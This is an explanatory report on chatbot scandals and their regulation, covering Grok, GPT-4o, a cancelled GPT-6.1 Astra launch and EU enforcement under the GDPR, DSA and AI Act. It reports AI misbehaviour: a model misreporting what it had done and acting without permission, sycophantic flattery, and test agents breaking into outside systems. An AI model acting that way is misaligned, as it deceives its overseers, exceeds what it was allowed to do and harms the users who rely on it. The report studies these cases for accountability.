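xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts since May 2025, when an unauthorised change had made the bot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Outsiders could therefore see that the company had changed the instructions again just before the antisemitic posts. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. The instruction required such claims to be well substantiated.

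Late on July 8, the line disappeared from the published prompt, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. xAI also paused Grok's replies. The next day, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

On July 11, xAI apologised and gave a more detailed account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update had accidentally reactivated outdated instructions. The fault was in the code around the model, and the model had not changed. xAI noticed the posts the next morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m.

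To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. From the results, it attributed the behavior to three instructions, which Willison (2025) also quotes. The instructions were to "tell it like it is" and not worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said these led Grok to put engagement above its core values and echo earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

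This account plausibly explains the worst posts, which appeared within a day of the faulty update, because an instruction to match a thread's tone would make Grok sound extremist in extremist threads. It does not explain Grok's earlier claims about "Jewish executives" in Hollywood, which TechCrunch reported on July 6, more than a day before the update.

The account also does not establish what role the published line about political incorrectness played. That line resembles the first of the three instructions that xAI blamed, but is not one of them. xAI removed it from Grok 3's prompt after the scandal, but The Decoder found a similar permission in the prompt of the newer Grok 4. The two models may react differently to the same words. Outsiders could not check this because xAI described its experiments but did not publish the results.

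### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (The Wall Street Journal, September 28, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. It sometimes tried to use external tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

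OpenAI turned to improving later models instead of trying to save the launch with a new prompt or a filter, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The cancellation was a setback, but OpenAI had other new models to sell. A company with only one might have decided differently. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before.

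The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o rollback to let deception block a launch, but the promise was probably not the only reason. By 2026, a dishonest model could do more harm because it also acted on users' behalf, and Zeff describes a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue. The decision was also easier than the one in April 2025, because GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on the formal tests, whereas GPT-4o had done well on them and only some testers had doubts.

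Checks before release matter most when a company cannot take a model back. OpenAI twice delayed an open-weight model in the summer of 2025, the second time for more safety tests, according to AINews. It said it could not recall the weights once released. A company can roll back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, only if it runs the model itself. A model that can act on its own carries risks even in internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 2026 lists alignment tests and close monitoring for models its own staff use.

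### How publicity drives corrections

In the other five cases, users or journalists drew attention to the fault, and the company acted after examples had spread.

| Chatbot | Where the fault lay | First measure | Time after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Learning from users' messages | Taken offline | About 16 hours |
| Bing | Model's behaviour in long conversations | Limit on questions | 10 days |
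| Gemini | Tuning of images of people | Images of people paused | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-4o | Reward signals in post-training | New system prompt | About 2 days |
| Grok | Outdated instructions, by xAI's account | Replies paused | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Model's behaviour, cause not explained | Launch cancelled | Before release |

Companies first changed whatever they could change fastest, which was often not the part of the system that caused the problem. A lasting fix could take much longer. Google did not bring back images of people until late August 2024, six months after pausing them, and at first offered them only to paying users.

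These faults were easy to publicise because one screenshot was enough to show them, readers needed no expertise to recognise them, and other people could often reproduce them. The companies also risked a fall in their share prices. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 4% on the Monday after the pause, much as iFlytek's had after the essay about Mao, though the chatbot may not have been the only reason in either case.

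BabyQ and ChatYuan were also removed in China after the public shared screenshots of answers that the companies had failed to prevent. BabyQ's offending answer, however, was a political opinion that an American chatbot could express freely. Publicity gets companies to act quickly, whether the rule they are enforcing is good or bad.

Governments can add to the pressure. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content in July 2025 after the bot insulted President Erdoğan, Maginative reported. Regulators played a much larger part in the later scandal over Grok's sexualised images.

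### Faults that users like or cannot see

Publicity is less effective at correcting a chatbot's faults when users enjoy them. GPT-4o's flattery did well in the A/B test, and people objected only when it became absurd. Milder flattery might have passed for an improvement. Someone who asks for advice about a divorce or a delusion and gets warm agreement has little reason to complain, even if the advice is harmful. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not focused enough on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

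Users may resist a correction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The restored version predated the April update, so it lacked the worst of the flattery, but the episode still shows that public pressure can favour a pleasant chatbot over a more reserved one. Some Grok users also demanded "MechaHitler" back, though Engadget describes them as trolls.

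A company can look for such faults with tests that do not depend on user approval, for example by presenting the same weak plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's and checking whether the chatbot's verdict changes. If it corrects the fault, it has to accept a model that some users like less. Lawsuits can also reveal harm that satisfied users never reported, and they preceded several of the changes for minors.

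Users may not notice slanted political answers because they cannot compare them with what the chatbot would have written the week before. The New York Times asked Grok political questions under different versions of its instructions. By July 11, 2025, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to The Decoder. Grok still leaned left on social issues such as abortion.

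One of these changes began when Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" over an answer about political violence and promised to fix it. When the Times later tested the July instructions, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents since 2016. Musk thought the original answer was wrong, but a critic would say his correction introduced the error. Under self-governance, the company decides which view is right, and most users never learn that it did.

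This kind of change is easier to detect when companies publish a chatbot's prompts or show how it arrives at an answer. In July 2025, users could see in Grok 4's notes that it searched for Musk's views before answering some controversial questions. It did so for a question about US immigration policy but not for one about the best type of mango.

xAI explained that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what the company or Musk had said. In a notice that Willison (2025) reproduced on July 15, xAI reported that it had changed the prompts to prevent this and published the details. If Grok had hidden its searches, the answers would have looked like any others.

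### Are the famous cases typical?

These six cases are a biased sample. People are more likely to remember a chatbot that praises Hitler than one that gives slightly poor tax advice. A fault that a company finds before release usually stays private, and Zeff calls the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case. Five public failures and one private success therefore don't establish that tests usually fail.

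Suppose a company's models develop 100 serious faults in a year and its tests catch 90 of them. Journalists learn of one of those 90 and eight of the ten that reach users. The public then knows of nine faults, eight of which the tests missed, even though the tests caught 90% of the total. But there may be another 200 faults that the tests missed and that users like or cannot see. The tests would then have caught only 30% of all faults, and the public would still know of the same nine.

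The bias therefore works in both directions, and better statistics would require a full list of updates, including the uneventful ones. OpenAI has provided a small part of such a list. It released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year and publicly withdrew one. Five updates are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the other four may have had faults that nobody noticed.

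The cases show more about how corrections happen than about how often they are needed. OpenAI's account shows that a release test can miss a fault because it measures the same approval that was used in training, however rare such failures are. A public record of incidents would help establish how often failures occur, but the reporting laws in California and New York target disasters, and probably none of the five public failures would have qualified.

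## How European privacy regulators blocked or changed chatbots

Privacy regulators were the first European authorities to block a chatbot. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had applied since 2018, but the AI Act was still a draft and the DSA's duties for very large services had not yet begun.

The GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU and process their personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. Chatbot providers process such data when they train on text that contains names and biographies, when users type in private matters, and when answers include statements about real people. A company needs a legal basis for each use of the data, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. It must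 also explain what it does with the data, keep it accurate and build in safeguards, especially for children.

National authorities enforce these duties and can order a company to stop processing data before they finish investigating. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so such an order works as a ban. Italy's authority, the Garante, has issued such orders against Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

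### Replika's age checks

Replika is a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. Users can set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On February 2, 2023, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, mainly because of the risk to children. Luka offered the service only to adults but asked new users just for a name, an email address and their gender. Replika did not block users who said they were children, and some of its answers were sexually explicit.

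Luka cut off Italian users and began to change the product. It asked for a date of birth at registration, made people who failed the age check wait 24 hours before trying again, and stopped offering sexual conversations to new users. The last change affected what the chatbot would say, and Luka did not describe it as limited to Italy.

In June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if Luka met six conditions. Most concerned age checks, the privacy notice and users' rights over their data. Luka also had to plan a way for users to flag inappropriate answers so that Replika would not repeat them. The company reported in July that it had met all six conditions.

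The age check was still easy to get around almost two years later, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), its final decision in the case. A child could register with a false date of birth, then enter the real one in the profile and keep the account. Users could avoid the 24-hour wait by using private browsing and a different email address. If a user clearly stated that they were under 18, the app only asked them to confirm that they were over 18. The Garante also could not find out what happened after someone flagged an answer.

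The Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka in a press release and gave the company 30 days to correct the remaining faults. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model. Luka appealed against the decision, and the case was still pending in May 2026.

### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after press reports and, on March 30, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's four findings: OpenAI did not properly inform the people whose data it used, it had no proper legal basis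 for training on that data, it did not check users' ages, and ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.

OpenAI blocked access from Italy and met the Garante by video on April 5. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet before the ban could end. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that the service was back on April 28. The Garante's later decision to fine OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), records how the company responded to the main conditions.

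| The Garante required | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| A notice explaining the use of personal data in training, for users and non-users | Published one on its website |
| A way to object to this use | Provided an online form |
| Correction of false personal data or, where impossible, erasure | Accepted requests by form or email but was still researching how to correct data |
| A legal basis other than contract for training on users' data | Chose legitimate interest |
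| An age gate | Turned away under-13s and asked older minors to confirm parental consent |
| A plan for real age checks | Chose the company Yoti, which checks identity documents or estimates age from a selfie |
| An information campaign agreed with the Garante | Arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements without that agreement |

OpenAI made these changes quickly, but several were hard to verify. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) checked that the link to the objection form worked, but could not tell whether an objection changed anything inside the system. The age gate relied on what users entered. The Garante strongly objected to the information campaign and later cited the campaign as one of the grounds for its fine.

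None of the nine conditions prescribed what ChatGPT should say about any subject. The duty to correct or erase false personal data came closest.

### The annulled fine

On December 20, 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, the first under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 data leak, identify a legal basis before training, inform people properly or check ages. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

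Neither penalty took effect. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and the appeal automatically suspended the campaign. On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the whole decision. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), deals with only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which was that the Garante no longer had authority over the case.

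Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator on matters that affect several countries. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on February 15, 2024. By then the Garante had begun the proceedings that led to the fine, but it did not decide the case until November. It argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 15, and it had sent the files on continuing breaches to the Irish authority.

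The court rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together. Under that opinion, an unfinished case should move to the new lead authority. The court added that it must be clear who may decide a case before anyone examines the details, including whether a breach has ended.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a June 2026 critique, argues that this may leave nobody able to punish OpenAI for its conduct at launch. The Irish authority's role depends on OpenAI's base in Ireland, which did not exist at launch. The court assumed that Ireland could take over, and other national regulators had sent their files there. But the court did not explain how Ireland gained authority over conduct that had already ended, so the objection is serious, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle it.

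The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law, so its judgment does not clear the company. The fine is void unless a higher court restores it, and the Garante "temporarily" removed its decision from its website after the ruling. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations, but by March 2026 no other European regulator had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

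A Chinese filing takes place before launch, whereas the Garante acted against a chatbot already in use. OpenAI could challenge the order in court and win.

The ruling limits fines more than emergency bans. The GDPR lets a national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, even when another country's regulator is the lead authority. Italy could still block a chatbot as quickly as it did in 2023, but it would need the lead authority's cooperation for a lasting penalty.

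### DeepSeek stays blocked

On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante considered this answer completely insufficient and on January 30 ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy. By then, DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

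OpenAI and Luka negotiated an end to their bans, but the ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum attributes this to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements.

The Garante's case concerned personal data, not DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan. If the company satisfied the regulator, the ban could end and Italians would get the same censored answers as before.

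DeepSeek has no base in the EU, so about a dozen national authorities are investigating it separately. *Establish, Then Escape?* warns that the company could open an office shortly before one of them issued a fine and, by the Rome court's reasoning, halt every pending case. But DeepSeek would have to prove that the office was genuine. Luka told the Garante that it had a base in the Netherlands but gave no company name, address or documents, and the Garante rejected the claim.

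### Invented accusations against real people

ChatGPT's false statements about people led to several complaints. In 2023, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to Poland's regulator about invented details of his life. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date.

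Noyb's next complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much more serious error. When a man with no criminal record asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the accusation more believable.

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but Noyb argues that a warning does not remove the legal duty to keep personal data accurate. Regulators have disagreed about where that duty applies. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to its inputs and outputs. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data may contain some of it, depending on the case. If it does, correcting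 only the model's answers may not be enough.

Correcting the model is difficult. A shop can correct a customer's date of birth in its database, but a language model has no separate entry for each person. Billions of parameters together determine which word is likely to come next, and the same parameters affect answers about other people and subjects. The accusation may never have appeared in the training text, in which case the developer has no false document to delete.

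A developer can train the model further on the correct facts, but this may change unrelated answers, and the false answer may return when someone rephrases the question or asks in another language. It is also hard to prove that a correction has worked. If the accusation still appears in 1% of answers, someone who asks 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never seeing it.

Changes outside the model are easier. ChatGPT stopped repeating the accusation against the Norwegian man after OpenAI added web search, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. Search also helps less when there is little about a person online.

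A company can also block its chatbot from writing a person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as imprisoned for bribery, and Guido Scorza, then a member of the Garante. Like the Chinese filters that react to Xi Jinping's name, such a block also removes true statements, and it affects everyone with the same name.

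According to Lewis Silkin, OpenAI warned in its 2023 privacy notice that the "technical complexity" of its models might prevent it from making a correction, and told people to request deletion instead. But a deletion, like any change to training data, has no effect until OpenAI retrains its models.

### Training data and political answers

Regulators have had more success with training data when they have acted before a company used it. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish authority, Meta paused its plan to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. It began the training almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on the models' output.

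The Irish authority went to court in August 2024 to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month. The Cross-Border Data Forum counts both cases as successes without a fine. The cases changed what the companies could use for training, but it is unknown how much they changed the chatbots' answers.

Privacy law can also apply to users. The Garante (2026) warned people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to create realistic fakes from other people's voices or pictures.

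The GDPR does not give regulators power over political slant. Its accuracy rule covers a false claim that a living politician took bribes, because that is inaccurate personal data, but not a one-sided answer about immigration or a false account of the 1989 protests that names no living person. The chatbot that described the late Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese weapons scientist would not have breached this rule, because the GDPR does not cover data about dead people.

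## What the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act require of chatbots

Privacy regulators in Europe can stop a chatbot only over how it handles personal data. Two newer EU laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act, cover more of what a chatbot does. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the DSA against the largest services and shares enforcement of the AI Act with national authorities.

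### The DSA's yearly cycle

The strictest DSA duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission has to designate each service, and the company then has four months to comply. The list of designated services reached 28 on August 31, 2026, when the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

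Every year, a designated company must assess the "systemic risks" from the design, operation or use of its service. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists among these risks the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The company must then reduce the risks it finds with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. It must also have a compliance department separate from the rest of the business and undergo a yearly independent audit of its compliance.

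*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that vetted researchers can request company data to study these risks and whether the company's measures are adequate. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is already public on the service. The Commission can also demand data and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

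These steps let a company choose how to reduce a risk, provided that the measure works. They don't prescribe what a chatbot must answer, whereas China's national standard requires a bank of questions that a model should refuse. To assess the risk that ChatGPT will give voters the wrong election date, for example, OpenAI could ask it for the date many times in each of the EU's 24 official languages and count the errors. If there were too many, OpenAI could make ChatGPT search the web for every such question, add a link to the electoral authority or refuse to answer. The auditor would examine what OpenAI had done, and researchers could repeat the test.

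The Commission can, however, reject a poor assessment. On December 3, 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the example of advertisements that use AI to impersonate public figures and falsely suggest they have made money from an investment. Meta had identified the risk of scams, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. The Commission suggested remedies such as verifying advertisers and training human reviewers better.

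Meta can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision. The case began in April 2024, so even the preliminary finding took more than two and a half years.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), an article by a campaign group, describes two similar cases. The Commission called Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". It also found that the shopping site Temu had used general information about e-commerce instead of examining its own service. A chatbot provider would therefore probably need to test its own product rather than just list the general dangers of AI.

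### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT is the first chatbot that the Commission has designated under the DSA. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). This is about three and a half times the threshold for designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT's total European audience is larger, since many conversations involve no web search.

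Under the DSA, a search engine is a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to general prompts and can also search the web. OpenAI had little basis for objecting to the label because it had treated ChatGPT as a search engine in its DSA transparency reports since 2024.

The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this might have helped OpenAI. Platforms generally have some protection from liability for what users upload, and the label would have suggested that ChatGPT's answers were other people's content. American courts face a similar question about Section 230.

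It is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. According to Stan, the DSA should now apply when someone asks ChatGPT for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. That conversation could also contain false information and may well influence the vote more.

The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with Snapchat's designation, which covered its social network but not its messaging service. But OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and they think the chat function could count as one. They add that OpenAI may in any case have to examine how the underlying model selects and ranks information, because this affects the search answers.

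Including chat makes practical sense because the same product writes answers with and without a search, sometimes within one conversation. A narrow reading would therefore make the duties start and stop between messages. But the law uses the word "search", and a court may not accept the broader reading. Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* quotes the legal scholar Joan Barata, who warned before the designation that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. Amazon and Zalando have both challenged their designations in the EU courts.

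OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's announcement, although some news reports gave earlier dates. The company has therefore not yet had to submit a risk assessment for ChatGPT under these rules.

The designation will also give researchers new rights. The German group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA to study whether Google's AI summaries reduce the number of visitors to news sites, and researchers could now study ChatGPT in the same way. OpenAI must also publish an archive of ChatGPT's advertisements, which it began offering across Europe shortly before the designation. None of these duties apply to chatbots that the Commission has not designated, even those that closely resemble ChatGPT.

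### Grok's sexualised images

Grok came under the DSA before ChatGPT did because it is part of X, which the Commission had already designated as a very large platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and a short instruction for editing it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how people used this to undress children in photos and put them in sexualised positions. Some images also showed physical harm. The images then spread on X.

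The best-known estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days from December 29, 2025, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate is based on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period.

The estimate for children depends on a small number of pictures. The sample must have contained about

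20,000 × 23,000 / 4,600,000 = 100

such images, and with so few, chance alone could make the true total about 20% higher or lower. The definition is a bigger source of uncertainty. The Center counted realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and did not examine the users' prompts. It therefore could not tell how many images were altered photos of real people or lacked their consent.

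The sample does not establish Vergnolle's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, or Euronews's (2026) figure of millions of explicit images made without consent. But even if only a tenth of the images that appeared to show children were illegal, Grok would have made more than 200 illegal images a day.

X first limited Grok's image editing in public replies to paying users, but anyone could still generate images in Grok's chat window on X, according to techyes' *X grok sexualized deepfakes eu investigation*. Later in January 2026, Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) reported that Elon Musk would stop Grok from making revealing or sexualised images in places where they are illegal. JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X* also reported new measures against explicit content. Under a block by country, the model can still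 make the images elsewhere.

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main issues. The first is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. The second is whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before it introduced features with a critical effect on those risks. Like a Chinese filing, this report is due before launch, but the company does not need approval.

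According to IT-Online, the Commission had already asked X for information about Grok in September 2025, including the antisemitic posts of that July. It also extended its 2023 investigation into how X recommends posts, because X had announced that it would switch to a Grok-based system. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* notes that the Commission prepared the new case with the media regulator in Ireland, where X has its European subsidiary.

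Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that the Commission can impose temporary measures if X does not make significant changes, or accept commitments from the company. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company. On December 3, 2026, more than ten months after the investigation began, Vergnolle still described its outcome as open.

#### What X's risk reports left out

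X had by then produced three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. X had to complete its first assessment by late August 2023, more than two months before Grok's launch, so the omission matters more in the later reports. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok whether it is part of X's service or a related system. Her full study has not yet appeared, and the Commission may interpret the law differently.

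The reports also underestimated the danger to children. They dealt mostly with age checks and minors' access to X, which overlooks children who never use X but whose photos other people upload. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item".

Omissions like these are a weakness of letting companies assess themselves. A company that leaves a feature out of its report will not test it or plan safeguards for it, and an auditor who checks only the reported risks may not notice. The Commission can correct the omission, but in this case it opened its investigation only after the images had spread.

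Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users worldwide in the last quarter of that year. If both figures are right, a more complete risk report might not have prevented the scandal without more people to act on it.

#### The earlier fine against X

On December 5, 2025, before most of these images appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million for unrelated breaches, the first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches. X sold blue checkmarks that misled users about who was behind an account, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and made it hard for researchers to collect public data. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to correct the breaches, according to *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse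 Violations Of DSA* (MediaPost, 2026).

Authorities in California, Australia, India, Britain and China have also acted on AI deepfakes, according to JURIST. Britain's regulator Ofcom has its own investigation into Grok.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to chatbots of any size, but most of its duties concern information about the product. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Companies must also label deepfakes, meaning realistic images, video or audio that AI has created or altered, and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to do this.

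Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, must also document how their models work, give information to companies that build products with them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

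Manipulation and harm to fundamental rights are the two risks most relevant to a chatbot's ordinary answers. The AI Act does not say which answers count as manipulative, so developers have to define the risk themselves and decide how to test for it. Developers such as Meta that have not signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models have the same legal duties as signatories but must show compliance in another way.

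Three kinds of authority enforce the AI Act's disclosure duties and bans. The Commission's AI Office oversees chatbots whose provider also supplies the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI in very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other cases, such as a shop's chatbot that runs on another company's model. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles AI that EU institutions use. Only the AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models.

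The AI Office has had the power to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. By mid-October it had sent companies its first requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. During tests that summer, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations.

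Both companies had handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Office's first known cases concern what AI agents do, not the opinions or facts in a chatbot's answers.

### The delays agreed in 2026

In November 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act and postponing parts of it. Parliament and member state governments reached an agreement on May 7, 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* records 423 votes for the final text, 57 against and 174 abstentions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*, the changes entered into force on July 27, six days before the main rules were due to apply.

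| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Chatbots disclose that they are AI; companies label deepfakes; the AI Office can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | Machine-readable marks for systems that were on the market before August 2; ban on nudification tools |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in areas such as employment, education and border control |
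| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys |

The Commission justified the delay by saying companies needed technical standards and other guidance before the high-risk rules began. Its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the new dates as a clear timetable. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the EU was pressing "the pause button".

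The 16-month delay to the high-risk rules matters less for general chatbots than for specialised ones. Whether the rules apply depends on how someone uses a system, so a chatbot that explains employment law is unlikely to fall under them, while one that ranks job applicants probably will. Employers can use such a system until December 2027 without meeting the rules.

### The ban on nudification tools

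The same changes banned AI that undresses people in pictures. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activities, unless the person has explicitly consented. A separate clause bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

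According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers tools made for nudification, AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it, and the use of a system to make such images. The safeguards rule matters most for chatbots because it applies even to those that, like Grok, are not primarily nudification tools. A general chatbot that edits photos now needs adequate protection against such requests.

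The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The 7% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Failing to mark AI-generated content can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

This ban is closer to a rule about a chatbot's output than anything in the DSA. But it covers only a narrow class of images, based on whether the person shown consented or on the protection of children. A provider can comply without taking a position on any political question. The provider still has to balance blocking too much against blocking too little, since a filter that blocks every picture of bare skin would also block medical illustrations and holiday photos.

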